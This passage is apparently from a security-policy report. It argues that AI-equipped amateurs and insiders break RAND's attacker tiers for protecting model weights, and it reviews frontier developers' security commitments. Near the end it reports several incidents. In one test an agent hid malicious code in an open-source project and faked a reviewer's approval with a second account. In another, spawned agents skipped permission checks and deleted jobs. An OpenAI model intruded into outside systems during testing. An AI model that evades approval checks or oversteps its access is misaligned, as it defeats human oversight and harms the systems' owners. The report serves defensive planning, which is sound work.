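Real attackers fall somewhere between these extremes, and AI weakens the link between skill and the other attributes.

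### An amateur who fits no tier

The table compares an AI-equipped amateur with the three lowest attacker tiers, as RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* defines them. The assumption is that AI gives the amateur the skill of an experienced professional and changes nothing else.

| Attribute | OC1 amateur | OC1 amateur with AI | OC2 professional | OC3 syndicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Limited | Experienced professional | Broadly capable | Experienced professionals |
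| People | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Time | Several days | Several days | Several weeks | Several months |
| Money | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Infrastructure | None | None | Personal | Major |
| Existing access | None | None | None | None |
| State resources | None listed | None listed | None listed | None listed |

The amateur with AI outranks the ordinary amateur, because they differ only in skill. But neither the amateur with AI nor the OC2 professional outranks the other, because the amateur has more skill and the professional has more time, money and infrastructure. The difference in time is the least certain, since $1,000 spent on agents might, under generous assumptions, buy about three weeks of professional work. The amateur would still have less money and infrastructure.

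RAND's definitions and its advice to pick the best-fitting tier put this amateur in different tiers. Under the definitions, the amateur belongs in OC3, the lowest tier that at least equals them on every attribute, although an OC3 syndicate has a thousand times their budget. The best fit is OC1, which the amateur matches on every attribute except skill.

Skill can make up for a small budget in some attacks but not in others, so even comparing whole operations rather than lists, as RAND does, doesn't give a single ranking. RAND reports that a zero-day sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, so an amateur who can find one saves at least ten times the OC1 budget. But that skill doesn't help the amateur pay a bribe. The amateur could therefore rank above the professional for one attack and below them for another.

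RAND also never claimed that its scale was exact, and attackers whose skill and resources don't match are not new. OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025), a standard format for exchanging information about cyber threats, notes that a highly skilled attacker may have very few resources, while one with minimal skill may have the resources of a crime ring. A rough scale can still be useful with a few such attackers, but it works less well if AI makes them common, because the errors then stop cancelling out and the scale consistently underrates the skill of the attackers at the bottom.

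An insider who gains skill can become more dangerous without moving up a tier. OC3 includes both ordinary insiders, who have access, and syndicates, which have expertise and money, and neither outranks the other. An insider with a syndicate's expertise clearly outranks an ordinary insider but still lacks the syndicate's people, budget and infrastructure. RAND defines OC4 as a much larger operation, so this insider stays in OC3.

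SL3 defences already cover much of what a skilled insider might try. But an insider may have legitimate access through one of SL3's two security layers, and a planner could be wrong to assume that the other will hold because employees can't hack.

### Two ways to misplace the attacker

A planner who has to give the AI-equipped amateur a tier can either move them up or leave them in OC1.

Moving the amateur up to OC3 credits them with ten people, a budget of up to $1 million and major infrastructure. Moving them to OC4, perhaps because their agent can find zero-days, adds legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. The company may then pay for defences against things that someone working from home with a rented server can't do. For example, RAND's SL3 includes regular sweeps of the premises for intruders and hidden devices, and SL4 adds vetting of investors and protection against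 eavesdropping on the equipment that stores the weights.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the two highest levels of protection for AI know-how to reshape how a company operates. These levels include isolated rooms shielded against electronic emissions, personnel vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. The two lowest levels add little to the burden of running a company. A company targeted by foreign intelligence services may need the stricter measures anyway, but an increase in amateurs' skill is a poor reason to adopt them.

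Overrating amateurs would also distort a risk model that multiplies the number of attackers by the expected harm from each. If 1,000 amateurs acquire professional skill and the modeller counts them as 1,000 new syndicates, the modeller is assuming that each can finance and sustain a syndicate's operation.

Leaving the amateur in OC1 avoids these mistakes but understates their skill. RAND asks for "moderately frequent" software updates at SL1, "frequent" updates at SL2 and "very frequent" ones at SL3. Slower updates are reasonable at the lower levels if weak attackers take a long time to exploit a published flaw. But in a Dutch government test, the attack framework ARTEX took over an outdated server in 35 minutes. A company that updates slowly because it expects only amateurs may now give them enough time to get in.

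At SL3, RAND tells companies to assume that attackers have unexpected access or capabilities, because they are insiders, have zero-days or have studied the system for longer than its developers. An amateur with AI agents could plausibly have a zero-day or have studied the system very thoroughly. A company that still classes such amateurs as ordinary OC1 attackers has no particular reason to prepare for either.

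### Which attack vectors depend on skill

Both errors come from treating skill as if it affected every attack equally. RAND's feasibility scores allow a more detailed comparison. A score of 1 means an attack has up to a 20 per cent chance of success, and each further point covers the next 20 percentage points. RAND did not sort its 38 attack vectors by attribute, but its descriptions usually make clear what would hold back a weak outsider. The last two columns of this table are judgements based on those descriptions and on the evidence about AI.

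| Attack vector | Scores, OC1 to OC5 | Main limit for a low-resource outsider | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software that lacks available updates | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 | Skill and working time | Easier |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 | Skill, or money to buy one | Easier, except for the hardest flaws |
| Exploiting flaws in machine-learning software | 1, 2, 4, 4, 5 | Skill | Easier |
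| Finding a neglected, less secure way to log in | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Working time | Easier |
| Social engineering, such as phishing | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 | Working time and skill at deception | Easier |
| Expanding access after getting in | 2, 3, 5, 5, 5 | A first way in, then skill | Easier once inside |
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 1, 1, 2, 4, 5 | Legal reach | Possibly easier by another route |
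| Placing a candidate in a job | 1, 1, 1, 3, 5 | Patience and a believable identity | Easier for some junior remote jobs |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1, 1, 4, 4, 5 | Money and personal contact | Little change |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1, 1, 2, 4, 5 | Access to the place or network | Little change |
| Direct physical access | 1, 1, 3, 3, 4 | Physical entry | Little change |
| Armed break-in | 1, 1, 1, 2, 4 | People and willingness to use force | Little change |

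AI agents can save attackers labour, for example by searching cheaply for neglected logins. A company might protect its main login well but forget an old one that administrators still use. RAND says that looking for such mistakes takes systematic, time-consuming work, but that exploiting one should be fairly easy.

Direct access to zero-days at scale is harder to classify. RAND had in mind states that can require researchers to report flaws to the government, as China does. No amateur has that power, but an agent that found dozens of flaws by itself would give its operator a similar stockpile without it. The Chinese undergraduates in Anthropic's report obtained more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The size of the stockpile matters because, as RAND explains, several layers of defence may stop an attacker with two zero-days but fail against one with fifty.

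Amateurs can afford some physical attacks but may be stopped by the difficulty and risk of carrying them out. RAND found a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. An OC1 attacker could buy five. Someone would still have to get the cable into the right office and persuade an employee to use it, and might be caught on the way. AI could suggest a cover story, but the attacker would have to tell it convincingly.

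Extortion is similar. RAND notes that even minor criminals can find out where someone lives and threaten them, yet it scores extortion 1 for both OC1 and OC2. The scores depend partly on whether an attacker is willing to go ahead, so the low score may reflect the risk of prison more than cost or knowledge.

Moving an AI-equipped amateur up one tier, from OC1 to OC2, would credit them with few abilities they lack. RAND's scores for the two tiers differ for only nine of the 38 attack vectors. None of those nine is in the categories for physical access or human intelligence, and most depend heavily on technical skill.

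Moving them to OC3 is a much bigger mistake. The OC2 and OC3 scores differ for 28 attack vectors, and the largest increases, from 1 to 4, are for bribery and extortion. If AI raised the amateur's scores for zero-days and machine-learning flaws to 4, the same as a syndicate's, the amateur's scores for bribery and direct physical access would still be 1. Every tier in RAND's table that scores at least 4 for zero-days also scores at least 4 for bribery and 3 for physical access, so no tier matches the amateur's scores.

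Skill alone would do even less to turn a syndicate into an OC4 attacker. RAND's table has nine attack vectors that score 1 for every tier up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, although the report's text counts eight. A few of them, such as reconstructing a model's weights from its answers or hacking digital locks, depend heavily on technical skill. Most of the others require force, tampering with hardware, influence over a company or its products, or long preparation.

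### Skill without access

Some attacks need two attributes at once, and then the scarcer one limits what the other can achieve. Suppose an attack succeeds only if the attacker has both enough skill and a way in, and that the two are independent. The chance of success is the product of the two chances:

Before AI: 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005

With AI: 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04

With perfect skill: 1 × 0.05 = 0.05

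Suppose AI raises an attacker's chance of success from 0.5 per cent to 4 per cent, and no further improvement in skill could raise it above 5 per cent. The eightfold increase would count as a very large effect in a study of uplift, but the attacker would still fail 96 per cent of the time.

An insider who already has the necessary access gains much more from the same improvement. With an access factor of 1, the insider's chance rises from 10 to 80 per cent, a gain of 70 percentage points. The outsider's chance also rises eightfold, but the gain is only 3.5 points. AI that seems to help amateurs most could therefore add more danger per insider than per outsider.

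Limits on access also become more valuable as skill spreads. If the company halves the outsider's access factor to 0.025, the chance of an attack succeeding falls by 0.25 percentage points before AI and by 2 points with AI, so the same defence prevents eight times as many successful attacks. But AI can also help an outsider get an ordinary login, so planners can't treat the access factor as fixed. If this doubled the factor from 0.05 to 0.1, the chance of success with AI would be 8 per cent, which is above the old ceiling.

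Feasibility scores might not show any of these differences. If these were the chances for one of RAND's attack vectors, the score would be 1 at 0.5, 4 or 8 per cent. RAND counted a score of 1 as infeasible, so even a sixteenfold increase might not change the list of defences.

### More attackers facing the same defences

Small chances matter more when many people try. If N attackers each have an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

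1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

| Chance for each attacker (p) | Number of attackers (N) | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 200 | 18% |
| 0.004 | 200 | 55% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 0.004 | 1,000 | 98% |

In this invented example, AI makes each attacker four times as likely to succeed and encourages five times as many to try. Each attacker with AI still fails 99.6 per cent of the time, so any sensible ranking would put them near the bottom. But at least one of them would almost certainly get in. A company could therefore place every attacker in the right tier and still badly underestimate its risk.

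The last line of the table is probably too pessimistic, because attackers who face the same company don't succeed or fail independently. If the company has fixed a particular flaw, everyone who relies on that flaw fails. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the company has a certain weakness, and each attacker has a 4 per cent chance of exploiting it if it exists. The average attacker's chance is the same as before:

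0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004

But the chance that at least one of 200 attackers succeeds is now about 10 per cent rather than 55. With 1,000 attackers, it is still about 10 per cent rather than 98. Once there are enough attackers to find the weakness whenever it exists, adding more makes almost no difference.

The company shouldn't be too reassured by this, because new weaknesses keep appearing. If it had a fresh and independent 10 per cent chance of leaving such an opening each month, the chance of at least one opening in a year would be:

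1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72

If five attackers each have a 4 per cent chance of using an opening, about 82 per cent of openings go unused. With 200 attackers, almost none do. As the number of attackers grows, luck therefore protects companies from their own mistakes much less often than it used to.

Attackers' chances can depend on one another in other ways too. People who use the same model may all try the same things and fail together, and an early attempt may alert the defenders to later ones. But one attacker's partial success can also help the next, as when one model built on another's progress in RAND's agent tests. Nobody has enough data to estimate the net effect for a real AI company.

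### If AI helps everyone

If AI lifts every tier, the order of the tiers may survive. This is probably the best argument for keeping a single scale. Grade skill from 1 to 5, matching the tiers, and suppose that AI can supply skill of grade 3 to anyone. Each attacker then uses whichever is higher, their own skill or the AI's:

Skill with AI = max(own skill, 3)

The five tiers' skill grades change from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 3, 3, 3, 4, 5. OC1 now has as much skill as OC3, but it still ranks below OC2 and OC3 because they have more money and time. If OC2 was at least equal to OC1 on every attribute before, it still is, so equal access to AI can shrink the gaps between attackers without changing their order.

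Attackers don't all use the same AI. An amateur with a good agent may be more skilled than a professional without one, and then neither would clearly rank above the other. If professionals and states adopt the best models first, as strong teams did with agents in the contests, the old ranking could hold.

The security levels have a problem even if the attackers stay in the same order. SL1 is meant to stop attackers with skill of grade 1, and in this example no such attackers remain. The amateurs (OC1) are still the weakest attackers, but their skill is now grade 3, which is more than an SL1 company prepared for. The company can't tell whether SL1 will stop OC1 just from knowing that OC1 is weaker than OC2.

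Defenders have AI too. A company that uses it to find and fix its own flaws lowers every outsider's chance of getting in through one. Fixing flaws does much less to stop an attacker who bribes an engineer or enters the building. Money and access might then matter more relative to skill, and the traditional ranking could become more accurate for that company. But a company that is slow to use AI for defence would face the full increase in attackers' skill, and RAND's single set of scores can't represent both.

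### Three ways to repair the scale

#### Rescoring by date

The simplest fix is to keep the five tiers and update their feasibility scores as AI improves. This would record the uneven improvement quite well. Each score reflects a tier's most capable member, so amateurs who use agents would set OC1's new scores for zero-days, while its scores for bribery would stay low.

Expert scoring is slow, however. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their results 14 months after their main workshop. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of task that AI can complete grows over such a period by a factor of:

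2^(14 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 8

Experts could update only the scores that are likely to change, but they might choose the wrong ones. In 2024, RAND marked seven attack vectors as ones whose nature could change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and the five attacks specific to AI systems. RAND did not mark finding individual zero-days, but GPT-6 Astra later found previously unknown flaws in real software in Irregular's tests.

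New scores would also change the security levels. Under RAND's rule, if the OC1 score for individual zero-days rose from 1 to 2, defences against them would belong in SL1, which would no longer consist mainly of cheap, familiar measures. Two companies using scores from different years could both meet "SL1" but have very different protection, so each level would need a date. Rescoring also does little about the skilled insider, because the OC3 scores already include the insider's new abilities.

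#### Adding a skill adjustment

A planner could instead keep the original tier and note the skill separately, for example "OC1 with OC3 skill". The planner would then use the OC3 score for attacks that depend only on skill, the OC1 score for attacks that need money or physical entry, and the lower of the two for attacks that need skill as well as money or entry. This takes minutes and at least roughly avoids both errors described above.

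The adjustment works less well when one attribute can replace another. A syndicate's score of 4 for zero-days partly reflects its ability to buy them, which the amateur can't do, so the adjustment would give the amateur too much credit. It also ignores AI's effects on working time and access. These faults may not matter much in a quick check of whether a company has overlooked skilled amateurs, but they would matter more in deciding how to spend a large security budget.

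#### Listing the attributes separately

The remaining option is to stop combining the attributes. Intel did this long before AI agents existed. Casey's *Threat Agent Library Helps Identify Information Security Risks* (2007) uses eight attributes to describe 22 typical attackers, from industrial spies to untrained employees. Intel's *Understanding Cyberthreat Motivations to Improve Defense* (2015) lists access, resources and skills separately and adds motivation, which the company had found significantly affected defence planning. Casey explained in an email archived by OASIS (2016) that the team developed its own system because it could find none that described attackers "objectively and orthogonally". Orthogonal here means that each attribute can vary without the others.

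The STIX standard took up part of this approach. It grades sophistication in seven steps, from "none" to "strategic", and resources separately in six, from an individual to a national government. *6.2 Attack Resource Level*, a copy of the resources part of the standard, credits Intel's 2007 library as the basis. An analyst can record an expert with an individual's resources without averaging the two. RAND cited an earlier version of STIX for some of the ways attackers vary, then combined them into its single scale.

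STIX does not fully separate skill from money and state backing. Its sophistication scale is supposed to measure skill, but OASIS describes "innovators", the second-highest grade, as well-funded professionals who work in teams, and reserves the highest grade for states. STIX can label an attacker as an insider, but it has no vocabulary for grading how much access an attacker has.

AI also makes the skill scale harder to use. OASIS's lowest grade describes people who run tools they don't understand and can't launch targeted attacks. An amateur with an agent may not understand the tools but still launch a targeted attack. Attackers in the "advanced" grade can create their own tools and have a solid understanding of operational security, which means keeping their own activities hidden. The firewall attacker in the AWS report had AI-written tools but left the plans and stolen data on an open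 server. An analyst would need at least two ratings for such a person, one for what they can do with AI and one for what they understand themselves, and perhaps a separate rating for secrecy.

Seven attributes with five grades each allow 5⁷, or 78,125, combinations, which is too many for any group of experts to score. Most of them don't correspond to anyone a company is likely to face, so a planner could follow Casey's example and describe a limited number of realistic attackers. Eight profiles, including an amateur with agents and an insider with agents, would need 8 × 38 = 304 feasibility scores, compared with the 190 in RAND's table.

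For planning defences, this seems the best of the three repairs, because it keeps the information that the other two lose. It wouldn't produce the single number that a board or regulator may want, but a company could still report a tier and a date as a summary if its security staff used the fuller profiles to choose defences. The staff could then bring forward SL3's faster software updates in response to skilled amateurs without also bringing forward its searches for hidden devices.

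A company that uses separate profiles could be tempted to spend its whole security budget on defending against the attribute that AI has changed most visibly. RAND warns that more protection against malicious code does not make up for weak physical security or employees who are open to bribery. An attacker with money and a contact inside the company can ignore the improved software defences.

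## How AI developers' security commitments describe attackers

AI developers publish promises to keep certain attackers away from their model weights. How a company describes those attackers partly determines whether AI makes its promise harder to keep. If it promises to stop criminals, it must still stop them when they become more skilled. An amateur who now works like a professional, though, may fall outside a promise to stop amateurs.

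### What the companies and the EU code promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its "ASL-3 protections" for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is the stronger of the two sets of safeguards the company uses.

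Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, rather than the policy, lists the attackers that ASL-3 should stop. In it, Anthropic promises to protect the weights against "most non-state attackers, including cybercriminal groups, hacktivists, and corporate espionage actors". Hacktivists are hackers with political aims. The promise excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build new attacks from zero-days. It also excludes insiders who are "sophisticated" or have persistent access to systems that process the weights.

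Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months that describes its protections and how well they work, so a decline in protection should appear in these reports. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to revise its list of attackers when AI makes them more skilled.

The list stayed the same in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), according to the security blog ai.rud.is (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic warned that AI is improving faster than defences, so attackers may outpace the company's ability to reliably stop them. It also expects theft of its models to become more attractive as it closes other ways of getting access to them without safeguards.

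Anthropic's recommendations for the industry account better for attackers' growing skill. For known weapons, Anthropic recommends that a developer show that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing weights. Because this standard is defined by an outcome, a developer would need stronger defences if small teams became better at theft. For more dangerous capabilities, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4, adjusted to the strongest plausible attackers. However, it says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

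Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*, published on 17 April 2026, uses RAND's scale more directly. According to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company now sets a standard called "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks. This standard consists of RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state actors".

An amateur with AI fits neither part of that description well. The amateur may now be more skilled than the broadly capable professional RAND designed SL2 to stop, but has less money than the outsiders the added measures are for. Some of those measures would probably stop the amateur anyway, but if Google DeepMind chose them by asking what a well-funded gang could buy, it might have overlooked what a person with very little money can do with an agent.

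OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, bases its requirements on what a model can do. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, lists three areas in which High capability triggers security controls: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself.

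Like Anthropic's industry recommendations, this is a promise about an outcome. If thieves become more skilled, OpenAI needs better controls to keep the risk equally low. But "sufficiently" leaves a lot to the company's judgement, and the group that recommends safeguards is made up of OpenAI's own leaders. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit California law and the EU code, and kept the framework as the foundation of its approach. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI was later preparing another version.

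The EU code's safety and security measures, set out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 10 July 2025), let each company that signs the code choose which attackers to protect against. The appropriate protections depend on a "Security Goal", according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). ASIS International, a professional association for security managers, says companies must specify which attackers their protections should stop, and must include insiders.

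The code also requires regular independent security reviews, but a reviewer could find that a company meets its security goal even if that goal describes amateur attackers as they were in 2024. Two companies could therefore both follow the code while preparing for very different attackers.

| Commitment | Version and date | How it describes attackers | Effect when low-resource attackers gain skill |
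|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 protections | Risk report, February 2026 | By type, with exceptions based on state backing, resources, skill and access | Stricter on one reading, unchanged on another |
| Anthropic's industry recommendations | Version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | By outcome and size of team, with SL4 for the most dangerous capabilities | Stricter, but Anthropic doesn't commit to them alone |
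| Google DeepMind's standard for misuse risks | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | By RAND level, plus insiders and well-resourced outsiders | Unclear, because the amateur fits neither part |
| OpenAI's framework | Version 2, April 2025 | By outcome | Stricter, as far as OpenAI judges necessary |
| EU code by Samwald and colleagues | 10 July 2025 | Each company specifies them, including insiders | Depends on the company's wording |

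OpenAI and Anthropic are more precise about AI's effect on people who want to build weapons. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares its models with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. These dates stop the baseline from rising each time a new model comes out. Anthropic's list of attackers who might steal its model weights has no such date, so a reader can't tell which AI tools the company assumes a hacktivist or a criminal will use.

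### A criminal who gains skill

Anthropic's ASL-3 promise is a good test case because it covers some attackers and explicitly excludes others. It covers, for example, a lone criminal with $1,000, no state backing and only enough skill to reuse known attacks. Suppose this criminal then gets an AI agent that finds several zero-days and combines them into a new way to breach Anthropic's systems.

The promise still seems to cover attacks by the criminal. It exempts non-state groups only if they have both the ability to build such attacks and state-level resources or backing, and the criminal has only the ability. The same wording would therefore require Anthropic to stop a kind of attack that it previously expected mainly from states and about ten other groups, which makes the promise stricter.

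Anthropic excludes states with new zero-day attacks from its security commitment because stopping them would take more security than it has achieved. If it can't reliably stop such an attack by a state, it may not be able to stop the same attack by an amateur. The company may have promised protection it can't provide because it expected attackers this skilled to have far more resources.

The word "most" offers a way out. Suppose there are 1,000 non-state attackers, and Anthropic's defences stop all but the ten who can build zero-day attacks:

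990 ÷ 1,000 = 99%

If AI gives 300 more attackers the same ability and they all get through, the defences stop:

690 ÷ 1,000 = 69%

Anthropic could still say it stops most non-state attackers, even though the number who can get in has risen from 10 to 310. The text doesn't rule out this reading of "most", but it seems less natural, since Anthropic probably chose the word to allow for the exceptions it lists.

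Anthropic's plan to maintain "equally or more robust measures" is also ambiguous. It could mean keeping measures that are technically as strong as today's, which Anthropic could do even as attackers became able to defeat them. It could also mean keeping the same chance of stopping an attacker, which would require Anthropic to improve its defences as attackers improve. The company adds that it can't make guarantees when attackers keep adapting.

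On balance, the promise becomes stricter for outsiders, because the list of exceptions is specific and the criminal isn't on it. But nobody outside Anthropic could easily tell if the company stopped keeping the promise. Anthropic wrote in its September threat report that AI lets attackers work faster and more broadly "with fewer resources", which is a good reason not to define the attackers it can't stop by their state-level resources.

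#### Whether the defences would still hold

A criminal with a zero-day attack still has to get the weights out. The February report lists ten controls, several of which would be a problem even for a highly skilled attacker. One limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. Anthropic doesn't publish the limit, but suppose it is 10 megabits per second and the weights take up 2 terabytes. Copying them would take:

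(2 × 10¹² × 8) ÷ 10⁷ = 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days

The attacker would have to go unnoticed throughout, and Anthropic also uses automated monitoring to look for unusual activity. Skill could shorten the wait if it let the attacker switch off the limit or get around it.

Another control requires a second employee to approve access to the weights. An agent in a test by the UK AI Security Institute got around a weaker form of this check. Ai.rud.is reports that in July 2026 the agent, which had internet access, tried to hide malicious code in a real open-source project. It registered accounts anonymously and used a second account to fake someone else's approval of the change.

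An outsider can create extra accounts on an open-source site but not at Anthropic, where the agent would have to take over a second employee's account or persuade that employee to approve the request. Anthropic also requires physical security keys and approved devices, so a stolen password wouldn't be enough. With these controls, lack of access limits even a highly skilled attacker.

These controls depend on the software that enforces them, and an agent that finds zero-days might find one in that software. Ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten controls in the public August report. There are good reasons to keep weaknesses secret, but the redactions mean outsiders can't judge whether the controls would stop a skilled amateur.

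### An employee who gains skill

The promise is harder to interpret when the attacker is an insider. In one part of the February report, Anthropic says that ASL-3 covers "unsophisticated insiders". A footnote defines sophisticated insiders as people who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. This definition depends on access rather than hacking skill, so an expert hacker in the sales department without such access counts as unsophisticated.

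This use of the word is odd but useful, because AI can't make the salesperson "sophisticated" by teaching them to hack, so the promise still covers them. The promise also becomes stricter, as it does for the lone criminal. It doesn't cover the researcher, with or without AI.

Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic excludes "sophisticated insiders, or insiders who have persistent access". The "or" suggests that sophistication means something other than access, perhaps skill. If so, the commitment could stop covering a salesperson who uses AI to become a capable hacker, just as they become more dangerous. The footnote is probably the better guide because it gives the only explicit definition, but Anthropic could remove the doubt by using that definition in both places.

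Until May 2025, ASL-3 explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change as it applied to weapons. It was most worried about many people using a model without safeguards, and thought theft was less likely to lead to this than a jailbreak (a way of getting around the model's restrictions). It also argued that the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" didn't significantly affect the risk.

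AI could weaken the argument about numbers if "capable" refers to skill, because agents may greatly increase the number of employees who could steal a model. If it refers to access, Anthropic controls the number through the permissions it grants. The argument about jailbreaks doesn't depend on employees' skill, although a thief who published the weights would also give a large number of people a model without safeguards.

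Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are far stricter about insiders. Once AI can automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic wants developers to ensure that even malicious employees with the highest levels of access, explicitly including the chief executive, can't use the models to cause a catastrophe. A company that did this would not need to decide which employees were sophisticated.

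### Incidents at AI developers

In the clearest recent break-in by people, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform in April 2026 and obtained an API key, a code that lets software use a model. Ai.rud.is reports that the key worked with several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors didn't get any model weights or customer data.

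The contractors' access seems to have decided the outcome. They needed some skill to exploit the flaw, but their work had already brought them close to a system that held a useful key. An equally skilled stranger would probably have had to find a way in first. The contractors then gained the use of a restricted model, which low-resource attackers also usually lack.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that anyone used the key for work on biological weapons and would worry much more about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation can copy some of a model's abilities without its weights, so a promise that covers only the theft of weights would not address it.

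Supplier access may also be fairly easy to get. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people used Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Outside suppliers vetted them, and Anthropic admitted that many of these suppliers could not screen out even the less capable attackers it worries about in biology. Most of the 50,000 presumably had no access to anything as sensitive as the stolen key, but an attacker would need only one badly protected system.

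Neither ai.rud.is nor Mowshowitz mentions the contractors using AI to find or exploit the flaw. The contractors may have used it, since they worked with AI models for a living, but the incident is not documented evidence of uplift.

In another incident at Anthropic, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start more agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake rather than malice, but can't confirm it because its monitoring didn't cover the employee or the agents.

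The employee's access allowed the agent to do the damage. Anthropic found out only because of the deletions. An insider who used a careful agent to copy files might not leave such an obvious sign. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover everyone who uses its most sensitive computers.

eWeek reports that an unreleased OpenAI model intruded into outside systems during internal cybersecurity tests. In response, OpenAI tightened network access and permissions, and paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it improved its safeguards. Mowshowitz traces a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to failures at OpenAI.

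AI didn't help a human attacker here, so the incident isn't evidence about uplift. The usual categories of criminals, employees and states don't include a model that acts on its own. The EU code comes closest to including one, because ASIS International lists isolated test environments, meant to stop models from copying themselves to outside systems, among the measures against insiders.
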